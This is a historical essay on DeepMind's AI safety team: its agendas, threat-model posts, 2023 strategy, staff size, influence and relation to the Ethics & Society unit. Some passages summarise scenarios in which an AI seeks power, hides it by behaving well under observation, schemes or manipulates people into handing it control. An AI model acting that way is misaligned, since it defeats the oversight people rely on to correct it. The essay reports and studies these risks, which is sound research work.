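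Shah told a writer who surveyed alignment research that individuals on the DeepMind safety teams had agendas but the teams had no unified one. He listed about ten lines of work they had pursued since he joined. He and Irving had used this variety to attract applicants, describing the Alignment Team as people whose views on alignment were so different that one wouldn't normally expect them to work together.

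This made sense for much the same reasons as Leike's portfolio in 2019. A team committed to one plan would waste years if the plan was wrong. Freedom also helps with hiring, since few experienced researchers want to work on somebody else's ideas. The team also encouraged members who disagreed to spend working time trying to understand each other, which may have been more useful than having the same people work in separate organizations.

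The drawbacks of this setup are easier to overlook in a hiring post. A project that depends on volunteers may stay small even when it is important, or stop when one person leaves. The theory of change is only a partial safeguard, because the person who writes it already wants to do the project, and a long enough chain of reasoning can link almost any safety research to existential risk. A manager's approval helps, but then a great deal depends on that manager's judgment. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a team without common goals is succeeding. These are inferences from how the team was set up, and no former member seems to have complained publicly about it.

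By the end of 2025, Shah told Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours, the team now mostly knew what it needed to do but struggled to get it into Google's Gemini models. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage some other part of the model. He therefore wanted more people who would do the obvious thing and see it through, and had less need for people who wanted to work out the ideal approach and write a paper about it.

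### How AI might cause a catastrophe

Team members had very different research interests, but they could still compare their fears about AGI. Between June 2022 and March 2023, they published eleven posts about threat models, which are accounts of how harm would come about, and plans for preventing it. One post reported a survey of members' opinions on the arguments that AGI would lead to disaster.

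*Clarifying AI X-risk* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, November 2022) is the most useful of these posts for understanding the team. It reviews the best-known threat models and sorts them by what goes wrong technically and how this leads to catastrophe.

They considered two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. In specification gaming, the system receives bad feedback during training, as the boat in Coast Runners did. Feedback counts as good only if it rewards exactly what a competent and well-motivated AI would do. In goal misgeneralization, the system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The robot that learned to fetch red things instead of boxes was an awkward case for the 2018 framework, but it is clearly a case of goal misgeneralization because its training feedback was correct.

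The authors pointed out that the definitions have some odd consequences. A failure counts as specification gaming if even one piece of feedback among millions was bad, even if that feedback made no difference. If a scheming system behaves well to avoid suspicion, rewarding it counts as good feedback, because the definition depends only on what the system did.

Either cause might lead to catastrophe through a system that seeks power because power helps with almost any goal, or people might come to depend on many AI systems whose interactions they can't control or stop. Kenton and colleagues found that five of the threat models they reviewed combined both technical causes with power-seeking, and took this as a sign that alignment researchers agreed more than their arguments suggested. They found no threat model in which goal misgeneralization led to disaster through the interaction of many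 systems, but said they had not looked at such cases closely. They left out catastrophes that result mainly from people's bad decisions about how to use AI.

They then asked how a catastrophe from misaligned AI would most likely happen, if one occurred. In their scenario, developers build AGI by scaling up existing kinds of models and training them on human feedback, with few fundamental new discoveries. This training rewards planning, so the model becomes good at comparing the outcomes of possible plans. But it judges those outcomes by a standard its designers never intended, mostly because of goal misgeneralization. It seeks power and hides this by behaving well while people are watching. Researchers can't read its reasoning well enough to notice. There are warning signs, but the people in charge don't understand them and do too little.

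In this story the danger arises mainly during training on human feedback, because planning is rewarded much more in the tasks people use that training for than in predicting text. Leike had helped to develop the method as a way of making AI safer, and the paper did not claim that it caused more harm than good.

The eight colleagues did not estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and they differed on some details. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because they discussed the subject with each other constantly. The exercise was useful because it made their assumptions specific enough to check. In a later review, Krakovna still endorsed the story but was unsure whether language models would become goal-directed enough to deceive people in this way. She thought the best models of the time showed surprisingly little tendency to plan for outcomes, given how capable they were.

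She also compared it with the "sharp left turn", a threat model in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. In both, abilities extend a long way and people fail to step in. In the team's story, though, the change doesn't have to be sudden, and alignment methods don't have to be fundamentally inadequate. It is enough for some of them to fail, as when researchers can't detect deceptive reasoning.

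### The strategy of March 2023

Krakovna and Shah published the outline of the team's strategy on 7 March 2023, based on slides for a talk Krakovna had given to trainee researchers. It represented the Alignment Team's views, and DeepMind had not officially endorsed it. They later changed the title because some readers had mistaken a few slides for a full account of the team's plan.

The team described training as a step-by-step path through the models it could produce. Some of the very capable models are safe, and others are catastrophic. The team expected training to reach a catastrophic one by default. They wanted to find the point where training went wrong, perhaps by rewarding a deception, and steer it toward a safe model from there.

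This takes two kinds of work. Components are methods for building an aligned model, such as debate and feedback on how a model reached an answer instead of only on the answer. Enablers help researchers see when a model is becoming dangerous. Krakovna thought Irving's team worked mostly on components. Shah's team worked mostly on enablers, as did the Strategy and Governance team under Allan Dafoe.

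| Alignment Team project | Leader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Mary Phuong | Test whether a model has gained dangerous abilities |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Vladimir Mikulik | Work out a model's reasoning from its internal calculations |
| Goal misgeneralization | Rohin Shah | Understand and reduce the learning of wrong goals |
| Causal alignment | Tom Everitt | Use cause and effect to analyze agents and their incentives |
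| Internal outreach | Victoria Krakovna | Explain alignment to other people at DeepMind |

The emphasis on enablers follows from the failure story. If a dangerous model behaves well while people watch it, better feedback on its behavior won't reveal the problem, so researchers need to test what it can do and look at how it reasons. The outline contrasted this approach with OpenAI's plan under Leike. Both laboratories were developing ways for AI to help people judge AI, but the DeepMind researchers were less confident that such methods would work by default. They also gave less attention to having AI do alignment research, which was central to OpenAI's plan, and expected others to build the tools for it.

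Their optimism rested partly on the advantages researchers have during training. They can start again, choose exactly what a model sees, and perhaps examine and change its goals. One reader objected that the model only has to succeed once. Another liked the plan overall but thought "mitigating goal misgeneralization" sounded more like the name of a problem than a way of solving it.

Krakovna and Shah also hoped that their methods would never have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, because researchers would use them earlier, while a model was still somewhere between safe and dangerous. This is probably their most important assumption. Researchers have time to notice and correct models that become dangerous gradually, but they may never see the intermediate stage if the change is as abrupt as in the sharp left turn. Krakovna and Shah didn't claim to have shown that the change would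 be gradual.

### Later careers

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain the following month. Anca Dragan was the main known arrival after that. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (October 2024), Dragan said she had been in her AI safety job at Google DeepMind for almost a year, so she probably started in late 2023. She was responsible for the safety of current models as well as AGI safety, and said part of her job was deciding the company's portfolio of safety research.

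Irving stayed through 2023. In February 2024, the British technology news site UKTN (2024) reported his appointment as research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. He started that April. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help companies avoid racing each other. He was also uncomfortable doing safety work that sped up AI development, a risk he had conceded to Filan in 2022. He still thought the arguments for such work were often correct, but was relieved to have a job he was confident was good overall.

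Irving left the institute in 2026 for family reasons and moved back to the United States. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit he cofounded to work on aligning superintelligent AI, with more emphasis on mathematical theory than the companies have. He has announced a $160 million grant to Resolution from Coefficient Giving.

Shah now heads AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind and was reporting on the team's work as recently as July 2026. Krakovna's undated MATS profile lists her on the same team, studying deceptive alignment and ways to test whether models scheme. She, Legg, Dafoe and Dragan contributed to a paper on AGI safety (Krakovna, Varma et al., 2025), as did Mikulik, who had left by the time it came out.

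Irving and Shah now disagree about how worried to be. Shah told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but that no argument had convinced him to expect it by default. One of his reasons was that developers train models on tasks lasting a week at most, so models should learn to pursue short-term rewards rather than world takeover. Irving told Reed, another 80,000 Hours interviewer, in June 2026 that this was "a completely wrong argument". He said a model could spend a week writing a plan that takes years, then carry it out in week-long steps, provided it had learned to correct its mistakes along the way.

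Shah and Irving also disagree about where safety researchers should work. Shah thinks company safety teams probably have more influence than anyone else on the technical safety of AI systems. Irving thinks the companies already have many safety researchers, and that a good number of them would do more good in government.

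## How large was the team, and what say did it have inside DeepMind?

In 2022 the team had the equivalent of about 20 to 25 full-time staff, roughly 2% of DeepMind. It could explain its concerns to colleagues, and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was sympathetic, but there is no sign that it could stop a project. Nobody has publicly described a case in which it delayed or changed another team's system before the merger of April 2023. DeepMind published little about its internal decisions, so such cases may have gone unreported.

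### Counting the team

The earliest estimate of the team's size comes from an interview in which Wiblin asked Leike whether many people worked with him on safety or just a handful. Leike replied that "we don't have that many people yet." Wiblin and Harris published the interview in March 2018, but it probably dates from the second half of 2017, because Leike mentioned DeepMind's release of software for training agents to play StarCraft and a public argument about AI between Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, both from that summer. The gridworlds paper has eight authors, which suggests a team of roughly that size, though authorship is only a rough guide to membership.

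By 2021 DeepMind had the "largest and most established" alignment team among seven leading organizations, according to State of AI (2021), an annual review of the field. Together the seven had fewer than 100 alignment researchers. The review's summary gives a lower figure of under 50 full-time safety researchers at the major AI laboratories, apparently because it leaves out university groups. If that is right, DeepMind's team had fewer than 50 people. State of AI named Legg as the team's leader, which supports the guess that Irving and Shah reported to him, though this may have been an assumption based on his rank.

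The best figure for the team's size before the merger is about 20 to 25 full-time equivalents on the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams. It comes from a team member, apparently Victoria Krakovna, who was correcting *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 survey of alignment groups that had listed over 1,000 staff for DeepMind as a whole. The count excludes the separate team for AGI strategy and governance.

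In August 2024, Shah and colleagues reported that the successor team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked how many people were on it, Shah said any number from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. He was counting the AGI alignment and frontier safety groups, but not people who worked on the safety of present systems or on adversarial robustness.

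These growth rates provide a check on the 2022 count. Dividing by 1.37 removes the growth in 2024, and dividing by 1.39 removes the growth in 2023:

30 ÷ 1.37 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 16

50 ÷ 1.37 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 26

The team would therefore have had between 16 and 26 people at the end of 2022, which fits the estimate of 20 to 25. This check is fairly rough. Shah said he chose one arbitrary boundary to calculate the growth rates, though he expected others to give similar results. He also counted people in a reorganized team, whereas the earlier figure was in FTE. Both figures came from team members, so they aren't fully independent, but a large error in either now looks unlikely.

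| Date | Estimate | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2013 | One part-time researcher | Legg's first safety hire | Anyone studying safety informally |
| Second half of 2017 | Not "that many people" | Leike's colleagues on safety | No number given |
| 2021 | Under 50 | Full-time safety researchers at all the major laboratories together | Probably university groups |
| 2022 | 20 to 25 FTE | Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams | AGI strategy and governance |
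| August 2024 | 30 to 50 | AGI alignment and frontier safety | Present-day safety and adversarial robustness |

Compounded, the two growth rates give a factor of 1.9, so the team nearly doubled in the 20 months after the end of 2022. Some of the 2023 growth may have come from Google Brain researchers who joined through the merger, but Shah did not say how many people were new to the company.

### A small part of the company

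DeepMind grew quickly too. Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*, compiled mostly from press reports, gives about 75 employees in December 2013 and about 700 in March 2019. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, a report on the accounts for 2020, gives over 1,000. The company's accounts for 2022 are a poor guide to staff numbers because, as the directors explained in DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), the people who worked there were "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies". Alphabet is Google's parent company.

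If DeepMind had at least 1,000 staff in 2022, the safety team made up at most 2 to 2.5% of them. In 2013 Legg had one part-time safety researcher in a company of about 75, or around 1%. The share may have risen slightly over nine years, but these figures are too rough to show a trend.

This percentage understates DeepMind's total safety work because it excludes Pushmeet Kohli's team, the ethics researchers and the governance staff. It is also a share of everyone at the company, including people who worked on protein structures or in administration. Even so, DeepMind was trying to build AGI, and very few of its staff worked full-time on whether AGI would do what people wanted. At Anthropic, then a new company with safety as its stated purpose, the share working on long-term alignment was 42% in 2021, according to State of AI.

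OpenAI's numbers were closer to DeepMind's. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post from about the end of this period, put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about 7 researchers in a company of about 400, or just under 2%. That figure covers only the researchers on one team, whereas the DeepMind count covered two teams and probably included their engineers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that DeepMind had more alignment staff, and no evidence that they made up a larger share of its workforce. By 2021, OpenAI had lost many senior people to Anthropic, including some of its safety staff.

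Counts for the whole field vary even more. State of AI's *2022 report launch* (2022) estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI laboratories, up from under 100 a year earlier. Some of this was real growth, but the later figure may also reflect a broader definition of safety, since the earlier one covered only long-term alignment. A team of 20 to 25 would be about a quarter of a field of 100 and a twelfth of a field of 300.

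The shortage of suitable researchers that Leike described in 2017 partly explains why the team was small. By May 2022 it probably explained less, because Shah and Irving were advertising engineering jobs that did not require a doctorate. They said the team would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. They also expected this to be the only hiring round that year, perhaps because DeepMind had limited the number of jobs or because experienced members could only train so many newcomers at once.

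### The ethics board and the autonomy talks

A small team can still have a lot of influence if someone with authority has to listen to it. DeepMind's founders tried to create such an authority when they sold the company to Google in 2014, and Google promised to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Mustafa Suleyman was the founder most eager to press Google for one, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

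Outsiders could find out very little about the board's powers. Soon after the sale, an interviewer who had questioned Legg in 2011 requested a follow-up, planning to ask whether DeepMind could take back its technology if Google ignored the board. Legg replied that the company wasn't speaking to the media. Online, one reader doubted that any contract would hold against Google's lawyers, but thought a dispute might get the attention of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Another expected the board not to matter. They were guessing, but they had identified the main uncertainty, which was whether the board could enforce a decision that Google disliked. Google and DeepMind seem never to have published a list of members or an account of anything the board decided.

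The founders also sought legal independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching (quoted in Slashdot, *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, 2021). In a video call that April, Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

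The Wall Street Journal's podcast summary, *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*, said the talks had gone on for years and that Google had ended them. State of AI identified the new board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and said it had replaced an independent DeepMind ethics board. All of these accounts probably come from the same unnamed people who spoke to the Journal, so their agreement adds little evidence.

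DeepMind's later accounts also suggest that the company had little formal independence. All of its £1,081 million turnover in 2022 came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research and development. Google had promised in writing to support it financially for at least another year. None of the three people who served as directors of the legal entity that year was a founder. The directors delegated daily decisions to management, so Hassabis could still run the laboratory, but he had no separate company board to back him in a dispute with Google.

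Independence might have given the safety team somewhere to appeal if Google wanted to go ahead with a system the team considered dangerous. After April 2021, most of the people hearing such an appeal would have been Google executives. But DeepMind would still have needed money under a different legal structure. ITPro reported that it lost $649 million in 2019, and whoever covered such losses would have had considerable power over it. The safety team is not known to have taken part in the negotiations, though Legg was one of DeepMind's founders.

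### Persuasion and access

The team seems to have influenced the rest of DeepMind mainly by persuasion. In early 2022 or shortly before, the Alignment Team ran a two-hour workshop on AI alignment for over 100 people, at least four times the size of the whole safety team. The subject clearly interested people outside the team, but attendance doesn't show whether anyone changed a project afterward. Shah and Irving told job applicants that they could opt out of this kind of outreach and concentrate on research. By March 2023, Krakovna was leading internal outreach as a separate project.

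The Scalable Alignment Team experimented on large language models, so it worked closely with the people who trained them, as well as with Ethics and Society and the governance researchers. Irving wrote that he wanted researchers to design technical safety methods and governance rules together. For example, outsiders might be able to check a model that could explain its decisions. This was a goal for the future, and it did not give his team authority over the models it studied.

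Members also had good informal access. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he worked in a large open office, with two well-known professors at the desks across from his, and could watch other teams' projects develop. All three founders had interviewed him for his job. A researcher in that position can raise a concern early in a project and may never need a formal veto.

Access of this kind depends on who is in charge. In August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that Hassabis was moving to a role more focused on science. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said in the same report that the company's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. He said his main focus was finding the clearest path to delivering the company's plans for its Gemini models.

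### The AGI Safety Council

Google DeepMind now has an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, which analyzes the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). It works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, an older internal group that reviews the company's research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president, chair the older council.

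It is unclear when the company set up the AGI Safety Council. Both descriptions of it date from after the merger, so they don't show that the technical team could take a concern to such a council between 2016 and 2023. The council's stated job is to make recommendations, which leaves open what happens when managers disagree with it.

The power to approve model releases is held outside the safety team. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves them, and an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members. These bodies give safety researchers more places to present evidence than they are known to have had before 2023. How often either body has held up a release is not public.

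### Did the team change any system?

The closest known cases from before the merger involve models that the team helped to build. Sparrow, a dialogue agent, and GopherCite, a model that quoted its sources, reflected the team's ideas about how an AI system should behave. The team's automated red teaming also found failures in a language model that DeepMind could then try to fix. But safety was already one of the aims of these research projects, so they don't show what happened when the team wanted a change and the people responsible for a system did not.

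DeepMind's caution about releases might be another case. AI companies were fairly careful about releasing new models before ChatGPT, according to the *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. Mallaby concluded that the incentive to move gradually "crumbled" once the public had taken to ChatGPT. Five months later, at about the time of the merger, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime." The safety team may have contributed to the earlier caution, but so might concern for Google's reputation or the lack of a competing product. Any influence the team had over releases apparently wasn't enough to keep competition from changing the company's approach.

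A sceptic can point out that Shah and Irving had good reason to advertise any success in 2022, when they were trying to convince researchers who cared about existential risk that DeepMind was a good place to work. The example they singled out of the Alignment Team's collaboration with the rest of the company was the two-hour workshop. If the team had persuaded DeepMind to postpone a risky system, that would have been a much better example for recruitment. Their choice of example, the team's small size and the failure of the autonomy talks together suggest that DeepMind paid for the research without giving the researchers much control.

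There are innocent explanations for the missing story. A company would normally keep a cancelled project confidential, and a concern raised early over lunch leaves no record. More importantly, the team was worried about systems far more capable than any DeepMind had before 2023, so its concerns, such as an AI seizing power, gave nobody a reason to halt work on agents that played Atari games. On this view, the team's job was to develop methods and train people for later, and it did that reasonably well, since its successor went on to lead Google's strategy on the Frontier Safety Framework.

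The favorable explanation fits the years of game-playing agents well, but it fits 2021 and 2022 less well, when DeepMind was training large language models that Irving's team thought could already cause harm. The evidence suggests that the team was respected and had good access to the company's leaders, but could only advise them. There is no public record of a serious conflict between the team's advice and DeepMind's plans, so the team's influence before the merger remains largely untested.

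## How did the team relate to the Ethics and Society unit?

In October 2017 DeepMind launched a research unit called Ethics & Society, its second group concerned with the dangers of AI. The safety team studied how to make an AI system follow someone's intentions, while the new unit studied whose intentions it should follow, how it would affect other people, and who should answer for the results. Neither group is known to have had any authority over the other. They commented on each other's research, and by 2021 members of both were co-writing papers about language models.

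### The launch

The unit's leaders were Verity Harding, a former government adviser who had managed policy for Google in the UK and EU, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant. In their 3 October announcement, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that the unit aimed to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI.

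DeepMind had been preparing the unit for 18 months. Temperton (2017), in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*, reported that the unit had about eight staff and that DeepMind expected it to have about 25 within a year. The safety team may have been about the same size then, but it did not reach about 25 people until 2022. It is not known whether the ethics unit met its target.

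Six unpaid outside fellows advised the unit: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the diplomat and climate specialist Christiana Figueres, the researcher James Manyika and, according to Gizmodo, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten. Coyle told Temperton that she would review research, attend workshops and give feedback. The fellows could only advise DeepMind, but they were free to criticize it in public because none had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

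The unit had six research themes:

- whether AI systems are fair, open to inspection and respectful of privacy
- how AI will affect the economy
- who should govern AI and answer for its mistakes
- how to manage the risks of AI
- which moral values AI should follow
- how AI could help with the world's major problems

The Ethics and Society unit would also fund outside research. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit*, the unit promised not to use its grants to influence researchers. DeepMind would always disclose that it had funded a project, but might not disclose the amount.

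Reporters connected the unit's launch with a dispute over patient data. In 2015 DeepMind had agreed to process records from three London hospitals, and it used them to develop an app that detects acute kidney injury. The UK's data regulator found in 2017 that the Royal Free, the hospital trust involved, had broken data protection law by handing over the details of 1.6 million patients, although some reports gave the impression that the finding was against DeepMind. DeepMind admitted it had underestimated how complicated the rules were. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) suggested that an in-house ethics team could help prevent similar mistakes.

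The regulator's finding can't have been the original reason for the unit, because preparations began earlier, in about April 2016. But critics were already attacking the hospital deal that year, so the dispute may have influenced DeepMind's plans. Mustafa Suleyman, the cofounder who spoke for the unit at its launch, traced the idea to his years as an activist before DeepMind, and both explanations could be true.

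Another worry was that a company owned by Google would hire the researchers who might otherwise scrutinize it. Coyle thought this fear was exaggerated. Universities reward people for staying within one discipline, she said, so a company could bring ethicists, economists and engineers together more easily.

It was less clear how close the unit would be to DeepMind's products. *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017) reported that the unit's researchers would work in parallel with product staff and would not help build products. But Suleyman told Temperton that he wanted specialists in bias and autonomous weapons to give feedback directly to research and software teams. He may have been describing a later stage, or DeepMind may not have settled the matter.

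### Two kinds of question

Suppose a court wants a program to predict which prisoners will commit another crime if released. A safety researcher would ask whether the program predicts crime or only arrests, which are easier to count, whether it still works in a different city, and whether anyone can tell how it reaches its predictions. Even if the program did exactly what the court intended, it could still be unjust, so an ethicist would ask whether its mistakes fall mostly on one group of prisoners, how a prisoner can appeal, and whether a court should use such a program at all.

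On an undated web page, *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, DeepMind said its safety teams were to develop methods for specification, robustness and assurance. It said the ethicists and policy researchers of Ethics & Society were to work out how technical advances would affect society and how to reduce the risks.

The division between the team and the unit was never complete. Legassick and Harding started from the premise that AI should stay under "meaningful human control", and DeepMind used the same phrase in its review of 2017 to explain the safety team's purpose. Engineers can try to build a system that people can stop, but someone still has to decide who should have that power and what they may use it for.

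Two of the unit's themes overlapped with the safety team's work. Nick Robinson, a commenter on an effective altruism forum, noted that DeepMind's page had divided "AI risk" into "misuse and unintended consequences". The safety team already studied unintended consequences, as in the case of the boat that circled for points. Bostrom was an obvious adviser on this theme, and his institute had already worked with Laurent Orseau on interruptible agents. But Suleyman said that a separate internal ethics board dealt with the challenges of AGI, so the new unit was not the main place to address them.

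The other shared theme was AI morality and values. A method for giving an agent a goal has limited use until someone has chosen the goal, and people disagree about what that goal should be.

### Gabriel on values and alignment

In their 2018 agenda, Jan Leike and his colleagues wanted agents to act on the user's intentions, and they considered only one user and one agent. Iason Gabriel's 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, took up what they had left out. Gabriel gave his affiliation only as DeepMind, but his subject suggests that he was one of the ethics researchers.

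Gabriel separated alignment into a technical part, how to build values into an agent reliably, and a normative part, which values to build in. He doubted what he called the "simple thesis", which many people assumed, that researchers could solve the technical part first and load whatever values they liked afterward.

Gabriel's main reason was that reinforcement learning agents maximize a total. Act utilitarianism, the theory that people should always do whatever produces the most happiness, has the same structure, but theories based on rights do not. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for each parcel and loses 50 for crossing a private garden. It will cross the garden whenever this lets it deliver at least six more parcels. A larger penalty would only raise the number of parcels needed, whereas a right is supposed to rule out trespassing altogether. Researchers can impose a strict constraint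 instead, but Gabriel pointed out that they would have to specify it completely in advance, and that agents trained this way tended to respect their constraints only approximately.

The argument shows that some training methods may favor some moral theories, which is about all Gabriel claimed. It doesn't show that the obstacle is permanent or that technical work should wait for philosophers to agree.

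He also considered whether an agent could avoid the problem by learning its values from people. Someone would still have to choose the moral expert it learns from or, if it learns from records of ordinary behavior, decide whose behavior counts and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel. Data about what people do can't establish what they ought to do. The same difficulty applies to Leike's reward modeling, where someone has to choose the people who compare the clips.

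Gabriel then compared six things an agent might follow:

| Target | What the agent does | A problem Gabriel raised |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take me too literally, like the wish that King Midas made |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean | I may be misinformed or intend harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behavior suggests I prefer | Many different goals can explain the same behavior, and I may be addicted to something harmful |
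| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A well-informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest, and other people have interests too |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Leike's agenda aimed at the second of these. Gabriel agreed that closing the gap between instructions and intentions was important, but thought an agent should follow its user only within limits. He preferred values because moral principles can combine several of the other targets. For example, a principle might let people direct an agent as they wish unless doing so would harm someone else.

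Gabriel looked for fair ways to choose principles among people who continue to disagree about values, and discussed three. He rejected the plan of finding the true moral theory and programming it into machines. He argued that even if someone found it, they probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so a powerful system built on it would impose one group's beliefs on the rest.

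The first was to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, with human rights as the leading candidate. Most people accept a right to protection from violence, but this right only covers what an AI system should avoid. Rights to food or health care would give it something to aim for, but they have less support. Companies and governments had also published many codes of AI ethics. Gabriel cited a study of 84 of them that found agreement on principles such as fairness and privacy, but large differences over what the words meant. Private companies had written more of the codes than any other kind of organization, and Africa and South America were underrepresented.

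The second method came from the philosopher John Rawls. People imagine choosing principles without knowing their own position in society or even their own moral beliefs, so nobody can favor themselves. Gabriel thought they would probably insist on safety and rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expected them to want opportunities for human control and to oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose.

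The third was to combine people's views by calculation or by voting, which can fail even in simple cases. Imagine that three people rank principles A, B and C:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

When three people choose among principles A, B and C, it is possible that two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever principle they adopt, a majority would rather have another. Gabriel cited results of this kind, which go back to the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet, and concluded that no voting system would be perfect. He still valued democratic discussion because it can make a decision legitimate as well as sensible.

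Engineers could not build anything directly from this paper, because Gabriel didn't choose between the three methods or produce a list of principles. But he established that designing AI to do what the user intends is itself a moral choice that somebody has to defend.

The safety team knew the argument well. Gabriel thanked Leike, Orseau, Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg for their advice, as well as Legassick and four of the unit's six fellows. This is good evidence that the two groups were talking by 2020, though not that the people he thanked agreed with him.

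### Joint work on language models

Both groups had reason to worry about language models. If a model produces a false medical claim, its training may have rewarded the wrong thing, which is a safety problem, but there is also an ethical problem because someone who believes the claim may be harmed.

In March 2021 Gabriel and Laura Weidinger joined four researchers associated with the safety team, including Everitt and Geoffrey Irving, to write about models that act only by producing text. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt et al., 2021) argues that such a model could deceive or manipulate people, and might even talk them into giving it control of machinery. Earlier safety researchers had mostly worried about agents that move around in the world, and some had thought that a system limited to words could do little harm.

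Kenton and colleagues drew on Gabriel's work when they defined alignment, but it changed how they stated the problem more than what they studied. They asked whether an AI system should serve an individual, a company, a country or all of humanity, and repeated his doubts about solving the technical part separately. They then pointed out that aligning a system with even one person was hard, and focused mostly on mistakes by the system's designers.

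The larger collaboration, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), appeared that December. Its 23 authors included Legassick and Gabriel as well as Irving and Zac Kenton, who both did safety research. The paper does not list the authors' teams. The work began in autumn 2020 and finished the following summer, over a year before ChatGPT was released.

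Weidinger and colleagues collected possible harms from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender, and from news reports and the work of campaigning organizations. They added others from their own experience. For each they described how the harm would come about, and marked it as "observed" if it had already happened or "anticipated" if it needed more study. The result was a list of 21 risks in six areas:

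| Area | Risks | How the harm arises |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text |
| Information hazards | 3 | The model reveals or infers private or dangerous information |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | The model produces false or misleading statements and people believe them |
| Malicious uses | 4 | People deliberately use the model for scams, disinformation, cyberattacks or surveillance |
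| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | People trust a conversational system too much or tell it too much |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | Some people get the benefits while others lose good jobs or bear the environmental costs |

Stereotyping was among the observed risks. In one set of tests by other researchers, OpenAI's GPT-3 associated "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. Other kinds of bias are noticeable only across many answers, such as when a model writes a thousand fantasy stories and never makes the villain a woman.

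The effects on employment were mostly predictions. Weidinger and colleagues thought widespread unemployment was fairly unlikely in the short to medium term. They were more concerned that language models would create a few well-paid research jobs and many poorly paid ones checking the models' output.

They also suggested where to intervene. If a model might leak someone's address, its developers can remove the address from the training data, train the model so that individual records are hard to recover, or restrict who uses it. They can also do all three. But a remedy for one harm may worsen another. Trying to stop a model from producing abusive language may also make it work less well for some social groups.

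The list covers the subject well, but it is less useful for deciding which risks to fix first because it doesn't rank them by likelihood or severity. The paper also left the benefits of language models for separate study, so DeepMind could not use it alone to decide whether to release a model.

### Did the separation matter?

A critic could argue that DeepMind assigned present harms to one group and future dangers to another, so neither saw the whole problem. The two papers' omissions give this some support. Kenton and colleagues set aside deliberate misuse, job losses and the unfair distribution of benefits. Weidinger and colleagues covered all three but excluded risks that depended on abilities several years away, and referred readers to Kenton's paper for some of those risks.

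Each paper therefore covers most of what the other leaves out, but neither deals with people who deliberately misuse a system far more capable than those of 2021. When safety team members later reviewed how AI might cause a catastrophe, they too omitted disasters caused mainly by people's decisions about how to use it. Other researchers at DeepMind may have been studying the question, so the omission doesn't prove that the company neglected it.

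In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi treated making current algorithms fairer and making advanced AI safe as parts of one problem, and urged researchers to look beyond the case of one person and one agent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which draws on their work, counts biased systems in courts, hospitals and mortgage lending as examples of misalignment. On this view, a lending program that learned to discriminate resembles the boat in Coast Runners, because both scored well on a measure that left out something important.

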